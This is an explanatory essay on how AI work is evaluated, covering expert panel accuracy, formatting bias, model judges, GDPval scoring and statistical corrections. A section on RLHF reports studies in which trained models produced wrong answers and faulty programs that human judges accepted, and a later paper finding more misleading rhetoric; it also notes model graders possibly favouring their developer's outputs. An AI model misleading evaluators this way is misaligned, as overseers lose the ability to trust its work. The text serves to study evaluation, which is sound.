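Raters can agree with one another and all be wrong. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked twelve people with teaching experience to score videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The narrator of one video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that cells copy their DNA during the first phase of the division. They copy it before the division starts. A language model caught the mistake, but all twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

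A tester can measure a panel's accuracy only by comparing its verdicts with something else, such as an answer key, planted errors, or a slower and more thorough check. Testers use panels mainly for work that has no answer key, so accuracy is much harder to measure than agreement among the judges.

### How presentation affects verdicts

Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in GDPval's first results, stood out for aesthetics, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 on plain text. These differences by file type may partly reflect differences between occupations, because the occupations that produce slides differ from those that produce plain text.

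The experts' written reasons also show that appearance affected their judgments. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other leading models lost mostly because they hadn't followed the instructions. The team then instructed GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, since GPT-5 was also told to check its work for correctness.

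Rewarding good formatting can be reasonable, since a client has every right to complain about slides with text running off the edge. The score is misleading only if a tidy layout makes raters overlook a wrong figure, and win rates can't show whether this happens. The same problem arises in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which studies a French website where users vote on chatbots' answers. A model's average use of bold type, lists and headings correlates at 0.60 with its rating. Formatting may sway the voters, or better models may also organise their answers better. According to the paper, only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed can separate these explanations.

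Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, with and without the change, and there were 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the human verdicts had a slight negative correlation (−0.12) with the added feature, so people, if anything, liked the altered answers slightly less. They chose the flattering answer only about half the time. Lists seem to be an exception. Models trained to predict human preferences strongly favoured them and differed from the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, so people must usually have preferred lists too.

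Style also rarely swayed people in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), where two annotators compared 320 research ideas with restyled versions and found equal quality in 90.9% of the pairs. However, they could see both versions and were checking whether the content had changed, which makes style easier to ignore. Both experiments used fairly short texts. A rater can't read all of a large spreadsheet closely, and may rely more on how it looks.

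Expert judges still respond to style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), they preferred human prose to AI prose in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers trained the AI further on an author's books, that figure fell by 44.9 points to 37.8%, while the figure for lay readers fell by 12.9 points. The paper suggests that the extra training removed the clichés and ornate phrases that had helped experts recognise AI writing. Style is a large part of quality in fiction, so the experts had good reason to care about it. But it would be a problem if an accountant judging a tax memo marked down sound advice because it read like a chatbot's.

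GDPval's raters had clues to which deliverables came from a model. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. How well people recognise AI work varies widely. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to questions about medication, evaluators identified at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers, which were typically more than twice as long as the physicians'. But *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which university lecturers recognised only 57% of AI-written academic texts. A tester can check whether blinding has worked by asking raters, after each verdict, to guess which deliverable came from a model.

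Clinicians may prefer one medical answer over another for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons by at least 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers from −2 to 2 for accuracy and harmlessness. Surface features of the answers explained the preferences slightly better than the safety scores did. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3, the second least preferred.

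This evidence is weaker than it looks. Elhassan and colleagues warn that the models answered different mixes of questions, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable. The surface features also include the clinicians' ratings of completeness, which overlap with safety because an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. When two answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose between them on other grounds. Still, a tester who wants to know whether answers are safe should ask clinicians about safety directly.

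### Errors that take time or knowledge to find

The *British Medical Journal* once sent its reviewers research papers after researchers had added nine major errors to each. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to about 3.0 for the three papers in the experiment. On average, reviewers missed around 70% of the major errors.

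Majority voting makes this worse. If three reviewers each independently have a 29% chance of noticing an error, there is a 64% chance that at least one notices it, but only a 20% chance that at least two do. The 64% is too high in practice, because some errors are hard for everyone. A panel looking for hidden errors should therefore share its findings before the final vote, so that one accountant who has looked up the tax code can convince two who haven't.

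Checking work properly takes time. GDPval's raters spent an average of 109 minutes on their first review of a task, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes experts needed to do one. The Remote Labor Index's raters spent about 11 minutes on projects that had taken people an average of 29 hours. A few minutes may be enough to see that an animation is broken, but not to recalculate a set of accounts.

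Language models may also learn to make errors that people don't notice. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. If people approve of answers that merely look right, the training rewards those too.

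*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are long out of date. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

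| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

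The models' answers were hardly any more correct after RLHF. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. Being able to run the programs didn't prevent the students' mistakes, because some faulty programs written after RLHF passed every test the students wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first test. The students even spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds rather than 540.

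Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these and other faults and re-ran one setting, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. The original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators also work with incomplete information.

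The criticism is convincing about what ordinary RLHF does to a model. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections don't invalidate its measurements. The study's judges accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. They weren't specialists and had little time, so the percentages don't apply to a professional panel. Such a panel's accuracy probably still depends on which model's work it is judging, so raters who reliably caught one model's mistakes may miss those of its successor.

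Later evidence on RLHF is consistent with this worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of a model's responses that got the top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. In one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false all became more common too. However, this finding concerns misleading language, not errors that experts failed to catch.

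### Remedies and their measured effects

More time is the obvious remedy, but Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed, so their results don't show how much extra time would have helped. Training has had disappointing results among peer reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect on the quality of their reports, though with a wide margin of error. In the *British Medical Journal*'s trial, reviewers who worked through a self-teaching package found more errors, but according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, the improvement didn't last.

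Reference answers look more promising. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors used the official answers and the relevant law to grade a model's answers to legal questions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.88, about twice the figure for GDPval's experts, though according to the paper the task didn't require legal expertise. Nobody graded the same answers without the references, so the references' effect is unknown. *ContextRL* (2026) did vary the amount of reference information, but for model judges, which caught more flawed answers when they had more of it.

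Many professional tasks have no official answer, and a rater who is given a reference memo may reject a sound memo that takes a different approach. GDPval's raters see two deliverables for the same request, which partly makes up for the lack of an official answer. If two memos give different deductions, the rater knows what to check, but comparing them doesn't reveal a mistake that both make.

A tester can also give raters an AI assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked members of the public to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models with help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker was more accurate overall than they were (87.7% against 75.1%). On the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only the fact-checker's search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%.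 Showing them its reasoning and verdict as well produced no significant gain, because people did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong.

The benefit did not last. When the researchers later tested people from the same pool, who had more practice by then, unassisted accuracy over all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Experts might resemble the practised group more than the beginners, which would be a reason to expect little from such an assistant, but Jain and colleagues didn't test experts.

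Dong and colleagues tested twelve raters with teaching experience. After the raters saw an AI's scores and comments, their average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73. The study had no control group that scored the videos twice without the AI's help, and the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. Measured against the raters' original consensus, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10. The team also planted wrong AI scores, and the raters clearly disagreed with only 44% of them. The raters seldom changed their own scores in response to the AI, whether it was right or wrong, which limited both the benefit and the harm.

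AI assistance may work best when the question is narrow and the evidence is in a known document. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met specific legal requirements, such as a consistent address for the debtor. An assistant that pointed to the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they took by about 26%. A tester could use such a tool to check the citations in a tax memo, leaving the accountants more time to consider whether the advice is wise.

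### Rare, severe failures

Severe failures are rare, so a panel would see few of them in a small test even if it never missed an error. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human expert's and rated how severe the failures were. They preferred GPT-5's work after all in 23% of ratings, and in just under half they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human expert's. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% in the catastrophic category, which covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or advice that would cause physical harm.

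The 3% refers only to work that lost. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so the figure is a little under 2% of all its work if none of the winning work was catastrophic. The team didn't ask for severity ratings of the winning work, though, and a rater who overlooked a dangerous error might well have preferred the deliverable that contained it. The team also didn't publish severity ratings for the human experts' deliverables, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's work was more dangerous than a professional's.

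Suppose a newer system goes through all 220 tasks in GDPval's open set without a severe failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent random draws, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)²²⁰

which equals 5% when p is about 1.4%. At 95% confidence, then, the tester can rule out only rates above 1.4%. A firm that used the system for 10,000 memos a year could still face some 140 severe failures. The limit is far higher for a single occupation: 45% after five clean tasks, and 9.5% after thirty. To get it down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 tasks without a severe failure. At GDPval's average of $86 per review, one rater for each would cost $258,000.

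These limits are too optimistic for a real panel. If raters notice only 29% of severe errors, as the peer reviewers did, finding none in 220 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%. Extra attempts at the same tasks don't help much. In GDPval, each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, but still only 220 tasks on which an unusual situation could arise.

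An average win rate hides severe failures because it counts every loss the same. Suppose two systems each win 60 of 100 comparisons. The first loses 40 times because of clumsy layout, which costs the firm using it $50 to fix each time, or $2,000 in total. The second loses 38 times because of layout and twice because it recommends something illegal, which costs the firm $100,000 each time, bringing the total to $201,900. If the second system improved its layout, it could rank above the first and still be far more expensive to use.

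The same problem affects estimates of how much money AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task if necessary spends about $307 per task instead of $361. They acknowledge that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The $54 saving would disappear if one deliverable in 500 reached a client with a catastrophic mistake that an unaided expert would have avoided, and those mistakes cost $27,000 each on average.

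Severe failures may also cluster in one kind of task. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians gave a failing score for accuracy or harmlessness to 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but to almost none in general surgery. If 1% of a hospital's questions were about electrocardiograms, failures on them would add less than one percentage point to the overall failure rate, and a random sample of 220 questions would have an 11% chance of including none of them. A tester who suspects a weak spot can draw extra tasks from it, report its failure rate separately, and weight it by its true share of tasks in the overall average.

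## Replacing expert judges with models

Expert panels cost too much for routine use. For GDPval's open set, Patwardhan and colleagues needed 1,980 expert comparisons per model. At over an hour each, these would take one person roughly a working year, and at $86 per review they would cost about $170,000 in wages. The actual cost could be lower, since the $86 is for an expert's first review of a task and later ones presumably go faster. It could also be higher, since the estimate uses median wages and these experts were unusually experienced. A leaderboard of fifteen systems would need 29,700 comparisons.

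Many testers therefore use model judges, which are language models that score work in place of human raters. Model judges are much faster and cheaper than experts, but testers have to find out how far their scores can replace a panel's.

### Building a judge and checking it

A tester builds a model judge by writing a prompt that contains the task, the work and instructions for judging it, and that asks for a verdict in a fixed form. The tester must also decide what other material to include. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes two choices in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In GDPval-AA, the company's version of GDPval, the judge receives the task, all the reference files and two deliverables, with documents converted into both text and images. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, the judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion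 from a rubric, but not the source document. This judge has much less to read, but it can't detect a misquoted figure unless the criterion mentions that figure.

One basic check on a model judge is whether trivial changes to its prompt alter its scores. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to a judge's prompt. They compare the judge with people only if its scores stay stable.

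A stable judge can still be wrong, and statistics calculated from its verdicts alone won't reveal this. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a small Claude model check 180 short science answers against lists of ten points each. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored no higher. The coefficient depended mostly on how much the answers differed in quality. When Zhu varied the answers in simulations but held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that its scores were too generous. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

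Professional work seldom comes with correct verdicts, so testers compare a model judge's verdicts with those of experts. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same pairwise comparisons as GDPval's experts. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by the same measure. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and had trouble with sounds other than speech.

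The gap in accuracy between the grader and an expert may be larger than the gap in their agreement rates, because a judge could agree with experts more than 70.8% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that raters err independently. Two experts then agree 70.8% of the time if each is right 82% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with an expert 82% of the time. On these assumptions, the grader, which agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, is right in about 74% of comparisons and makes nearly one and a half times as many mistakes as an expert. If it also shares some of the experts' mistakes, such as favoring neat layout, it is right less often than that.

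The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Lower agreement alone doesn't prove favouritism, because a grader that was too harsh on those models would also agree less with experts, and experts agree less with each other about strong models. But any error that depends on which model produced the work is serious, because it can change the ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't regard the grader as a full substitute.

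### GDPval-AA and what its scores mean

GDPval-AA uses GDPval's 220 public tasks but replaces the expert judges with models and the human deliverables with those of other AI systems. Each system gets up to 250 turns per task and the same tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code. A judge then compares two systems' deliverables for the same task and isn't told which systems produced them. The software draws the judge from a panel of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) and randomises which deliverable comes first. Early comparisons spread each system across tasks, judges and opponents. Later ones mostly pair systems with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative. A statistical model converts the results into Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600 points.

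Readers can use the scores to compare systems that Artificial Analysis has run under the same version of the test, if the gaps are large enough. On the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. If those errors are independent, the margin for a difference between two ratings is about 37 points, so the leaderboard doesn't show which of the three is best. Qwen4 Max, with 1,809, is clearly behind the leader.

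These ratings can't be converted into GDPval's win rates against human experts because the judges, opponents and tools are all different. Artificial Analysis warns that its versions of GDP.pdf and of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey are not directly comparable with the originals because of such differences. The meaning of a rating has also changed over time. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 2 in June, the scale set human performance at 1,000, but version 2.1 ties it to a DeepSeek model instead. A rating of 1,866 therefore doesn't show that a system is better than an accountant, or even that its tax memos are fit to send to a client.

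### The ceiling on a single judge

Adding tasks doesn't remove a judge's liking for a particular system's work. If one model judge has a taste for the way system A writes, it will probably reward A on the thousandth memo as it did on the first, and the extra memos will only measure that taste more precisely. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out how much this matters using generalisability theory, with AI systems in place of trainees and model judges in place of accountants. If s stands for the system, t for the task and j for the judge, the error variance in a comparison of systems is

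var(st)/nt + var(sj)/nj + var(stj,e)/(nt·nj)

where nt is the number of tasks and nj the number of judges. As the number of tasks grows, the first and last terms shrink towards zero, but the middle term, the system-by-judge interaction, stays the same. With one judge, the reliability coefficient therefore can't exceed

var(s) / [var(s) + var(sj)]

however many tasks the tester adds. The same limit applies to people. In the trainee example, the components of 0.30 for trainees and 0.02 for the trainee-by-rater interaction give a ceiling of 0.94 for a single accountant, which is too high to cause much trouble.

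To measure the ceiling for model judges, Anand collected about 350,000 judgements. The 42 systems were 14 models, each run with three different prompts. They answered questions from three public chatbot question sets (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and one that Anand built. Nine judges scored every answer from 0 to 5, three times each. Six were current models, which Anand treats as the main panel. To study how judges differ, Anand added a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a copy of one of the six that ran through a different provider. The table gives the ceiling for one judge drawn from each panel, and how many such judges a tester needs to reach a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 questions.

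| Questions | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed, six current | Judges needed, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 | 2 |
| Anand's own set | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 | 2 |

A ceiling is therefore meaningful only if the tester specifies which judges are acceptable. With current models, a single judge can reach 0.80 on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench it falls just short, though the margin of error (0.68 to 0.87) means the true ceiling could be above or below 0.80.

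Anand's conclusion that testers should spend money on judges before tasks goes too far, because the figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench results largely from using only 30 questions. Anand's estimates for that set are about 0.044 for var(s) and 0.286 for var(st). A coefficient of 0.80 allows an error variance of 0.011, and with 30 questions the system-by-task interaction alone accounts for 0.0095 of it. This leaves so little for error from the judges that a great many judges are needed. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions, the same estimates imply that five judges would be enough, and the test would need fewer judgements in total. Anand's own calculation of the best way to spend a fixed budget on MT-Bench also supports using more questions, since it goes from 30 questions and four judges to 108 questions and ten judges as the budget grows.

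A panel also helps only if its members differ. In a separate test with five open-weight models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Running one model through two providers added almost no independence. GDPval-AA uses three judges, each from a different developer. Only one judge grades each comparison, but all three grade each system over many comparisons, so their individual preferences average out much as they would with a full panel.

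Running the same model repeatedly is much less useful than adding different models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 short texts. Five runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely with one another, but averaging them raised the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78. One run each from three models raised it to 0.87. Because the scores are simulated, the sizes of these gains are only illustrative, but the reason for the difference applies generally. Repetition averages out random variation between runs but doesn't change a model's fixed preferences.

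### Scores, comparisons and the order of answers

The ceiling also depends on how the judges are asked to score. Anand repeated the MT-Bench experiment with the benchmark's original instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, questions and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.80 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The experiment doesn't show which of the three changes helped most.

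Pairwise comparison raised the single-judge ceiling much further. Four judges chose between each system's answer and one by GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, the ceiling was 0.986, with a margin of error from 0.934 to 1.000. Judges who use a scale from 0 to 5 differently can apparently still agree on which of two answers is better. The estimate comes from only 11 systems with complete data, but even the bottom of its range is higher than every ceiling Anand estimated for scores.

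Anand says that one judge is then enough. That is true for ranking a field as varied as this one, in which win rates against GPT-4o mini ranged from 10% to 87%. It is not true for separating similar systems. As with the trainees, a wide field makes the coefficient high, even if the judge has distinct tastes. Anand puts the system-by-judge component at 0.0011 for win rates on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited questions and one judge, the smallest difference in win rate that a test could reliably detect is therefore

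1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points. With 220 questions like these, it would be about 11 points. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand found was 7 points, so many of them were probably too small for a single judge to detect.

Comparisons also introduce an order bias that separate scores don't have. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them. A tester who always put the new system first could therefore report a gain larger than the typical published one even if the system hadn't improved. Testers can reduce this bias by running every comparison in both orders, or by randomising the order as GDPval-AA does, so that each system comes first about half the time. In Anand's audit of recent papers, only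 about 16% of those with judged comparisons controlled for order.

### Model judges and human experts on the same work

Human raters also face this ceiling, and in one dataset theirs was lower than the model judges'. Anand used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowd workers each rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. The system-by-rater variance was 0.34 times the variance between systems for the experts, 0.67 times for the crowd workers, and 0.07 to 0.13 times for the model judges. These ratios imply a ceiling of 0.75 for one expert, 0.60 for one crowd worker, and about 0.88 to 0.93 for one model judge.

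Anand concludes that replacing models with people makes the measurement less precise and far more expensive. This conclusion is premature for professional work. The figures cover one quality of one old kind of task, and Anand admits that this probably makes the models look better than they are. Three experts are also too few for a good estimate of how much experts differ, and a tax memo gives accountants much more to check than a news summary does.

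In the same data, more consistent judging was only somewhat more accurate. Going from one model judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with the experts' consensus only from 0.596 to 0.710. If no systems tied, the judges put about 86% of pairs of systems in the experts' order, up from 80%. The model judges also found only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with about 19% for random guessing.

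### Screening tasks for how well they separate systems

Choosing tasks on which systems differ can also make a test more reliable. For the fourth set of questions, Anand started with 71 candidates, had a judge from outside the main panel score five systems on each, and kept the 38 on which the scores varied most. The main study used 30 of these, and the variance between systems was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench.

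Screening also increased the interactions, because questions that separate systems tend to rank them differently. With all nine judges, the screened set had a lower ceiling than Arena-Hard, whose questions Anand drew at random. Among ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% of the variance in scores on the screened questions, against 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Questions that distinguish old models from new ones may be little help in comparing the best models.

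Screening, like choosing tasks because a model fails them, means that the average no longer estimates performance in the target domain. Anand accepts this drawback and describes the screened set as a measuring instrument, not a sample of any body of work.

### Correcting many model scores with a few expert ones

A tester can combine the cheapness of model judges with the authority of experts. Suppose a model judge marks 1,000 tax memos by one system and gives them an average of 7.4 out of 10. Accountants then mark 50 of these memos, chosen at random. On those 50, the accountants' average is 6.3 and the judge's is 7.1, so the judge is too generous by 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from 7.4 gives a corrected average of 6.6. In general,

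corrected average = judge's average on all the work + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the sample

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023. The judge may be badly biased, but the estimate is still right on average, because the random sample measures the bias. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. If the accountants' marks have a standard deviation of 2, their 50 marks alone give a standard error of 2/√50, or 0.28. If the judge's marks have a standard deviation of 1.8, and the differences between the two sets of marks have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected average has a standard error of approximately

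√(1²/50 + 1.8²/1000) ≈ 0.15

The accountants would have to mark about 170 memos to do as well on their own.

The gain shrinks quickly as the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the experts' marks falls. A refined version of the method gives the judge's marks less weight when ρ is low. At best, it makes each expert mark worth 1/(1 − ρ²) marks. With the example's correlation of 0.87, the expert sample is effectively about four times as large, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 1.3 times as large, however many memos the judge marks.

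Real correlations can be that low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination. Each model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. At that level, adding model scores would make 100 human scores as informative as at most about 130 to 150 human scores alone. Although the models' correlations were similar, the harshest model scored essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

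Differences in severity are easy to correct. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to get most of the benefit of such a correction. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. The remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which no adjustment to the average can fix. Similarly, the 0.8-point correction gives a good estimate for the 1,000 memos together, but an individual memo's mark may still be far too high.

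The correction also addresses the ceiling on a single judge, provided that the accountants mark a separate sample from each system. If the judge favours system A, the sample of A's memos shows by how much. At GDPval's prices, 50 reviews cost $4,300 per system, compared with $170,000 for a full panel. But a tester can't estimate the correction on A's memos and apply it to B's, because the judge may treat B differently. That would be particularly risky with a grader like GDPval's, whose agreement with experts varies with who made the model.

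The correction can also fail if the expert sample isn't random. If the accountants mark only short memos because these take less time, and the judge is accurate on short memos but too generous to long ones, the correction will be too small. A tester may deliberately sample more long memos, as long as the calculation weights them as in a stratified sample.

It also fails when the judge changes after the experts have done their marking. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same developers, and in every pair the newer judge's scores differed systematically from the older one's, by up to 133 points. As with drift in a human panel, such a shift can be mistaken for a change in the work itself. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A provider withdrew one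 of the judges during the study, so keeping the same version isn't always possible.

Rare failures are another problem. If 1% of the memos contain a disastrous mistake that the judge misses, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The corrected average will then usually be slightly too high, and its calculated margin of error too narrow.

### Errors inherited from the panel

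All these methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. In the experiment with teaching videos, a language model caught a mistake about meiosis that all twelve raters accepted. A tester who checked the model against the raters would have counted this as an error by the model. Statistically correcting the model's scores to match the experts' would make them less accurate in such cases. Suppose a model judge finds a misread section of the tax code in a tenth of the memos and takes off 3 points each time, while the accountants miss the mistake every time. The correction adds 0.3 points back to the system's average score, cancelling deductions that were right. Collecting more expert marks would make the tester more confident in the wrong average.

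Experts and models may also share a bias, for example toward longer answers, and comparing their scores won't expose it. On the three public question sets, Anand found that longer answers tended to get higher scores, and that length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems. Some of this may be deserved, since a fuller answer can be a better one. In Kishore's simulation, the model judges rewarded length more than the human raters did, yet the two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.88 and the model judges passed the usual agreement checks. Kishore could detect the bias by testing whether the gap between the models' and the humans' scores grew with length, but this test would have missed it if the humans had overvalued length just as much.

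*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that, on tasks with known answers, rankings of models from pairwise comparisons strongly agreed with rankings by accuracy. A judge can make many mistakes and still rank systems correctly if the mistakes affect all the systems alike. It is less clear whether this holds for professional deliverables, which have no answer key and may have errors buried in a spreadsheet. A tester can check by planting errors in some memos and giving them to both the accountants and the model judge. If the judge catches more of the errors than the accountants do, the tester should stop measuring the judge's accuracy on that kind of error by its agreement with the accountants.

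## How models differ from people as test takers

The statistics of task sampling come from tests of pupils, sailors and doctors, and most of them apply to language models too. An average score over forty tax memos has a margin of error whether a person or a model wrote them, and either a trainee or a model may do well on memos about home offices and badly on memos about inheritances. The practical limits differ because a trainee tires after a day of memos, while a language model can attempt hundreds overnight and repeat each one with no memory of earlier attempts.

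A model's attempts are also cheap. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's deliverable in GDPval's open set cost 474 times as much as one by GPT-5. The number of tasks in an AI test therefore depends mainly on how many the tester can afford to write and grade.

An examiner of people can also assume that a candidate who can do the hard part of a job can do the easy part. A licensing exam for accountants doesn't need to check whether candidates can save a readable PDF, because anyone who can work out depreciation can do that too. Testers can't assume this of AI systems. In GDPval, GPT-5 calculated well but often produced PDFs with black squares until OpenAI changed the prompt.

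### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes two things a tester might mean by a system's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the system does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those. This reference uses "generalisation" for the step from the first to the second.

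The two usually have nearly the same estimate but different margins of error. If the claim concerns only the fixed questions, the only uncertainty is that the system might answer the same question differently next time, and enough repeated attempts remove it. Generalised accuracy has a second source of uncertainty, because another set of similar questions might have suited the system better or worse. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard errors are

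benchmark accuracy: √[within/(n·k)]

generalised accuracy: √[between/n + within/(n·k)]

where "within" is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and "between" is the variance of the system's success rate from question to question. The table applies these formulas to 220 tasks and a system that succeeds half the time, with invented variances of 0.10 within tasks and 0.15 between them.

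| Attempts per task | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.6 points |

The last column is the relevant one for judging tax work in general, rather than 220 particular files. In that column, repeating the same tasks soon stops reducing the error, and only new tasks reduce it further. The formula also assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool, but GDPval's tasks were not.

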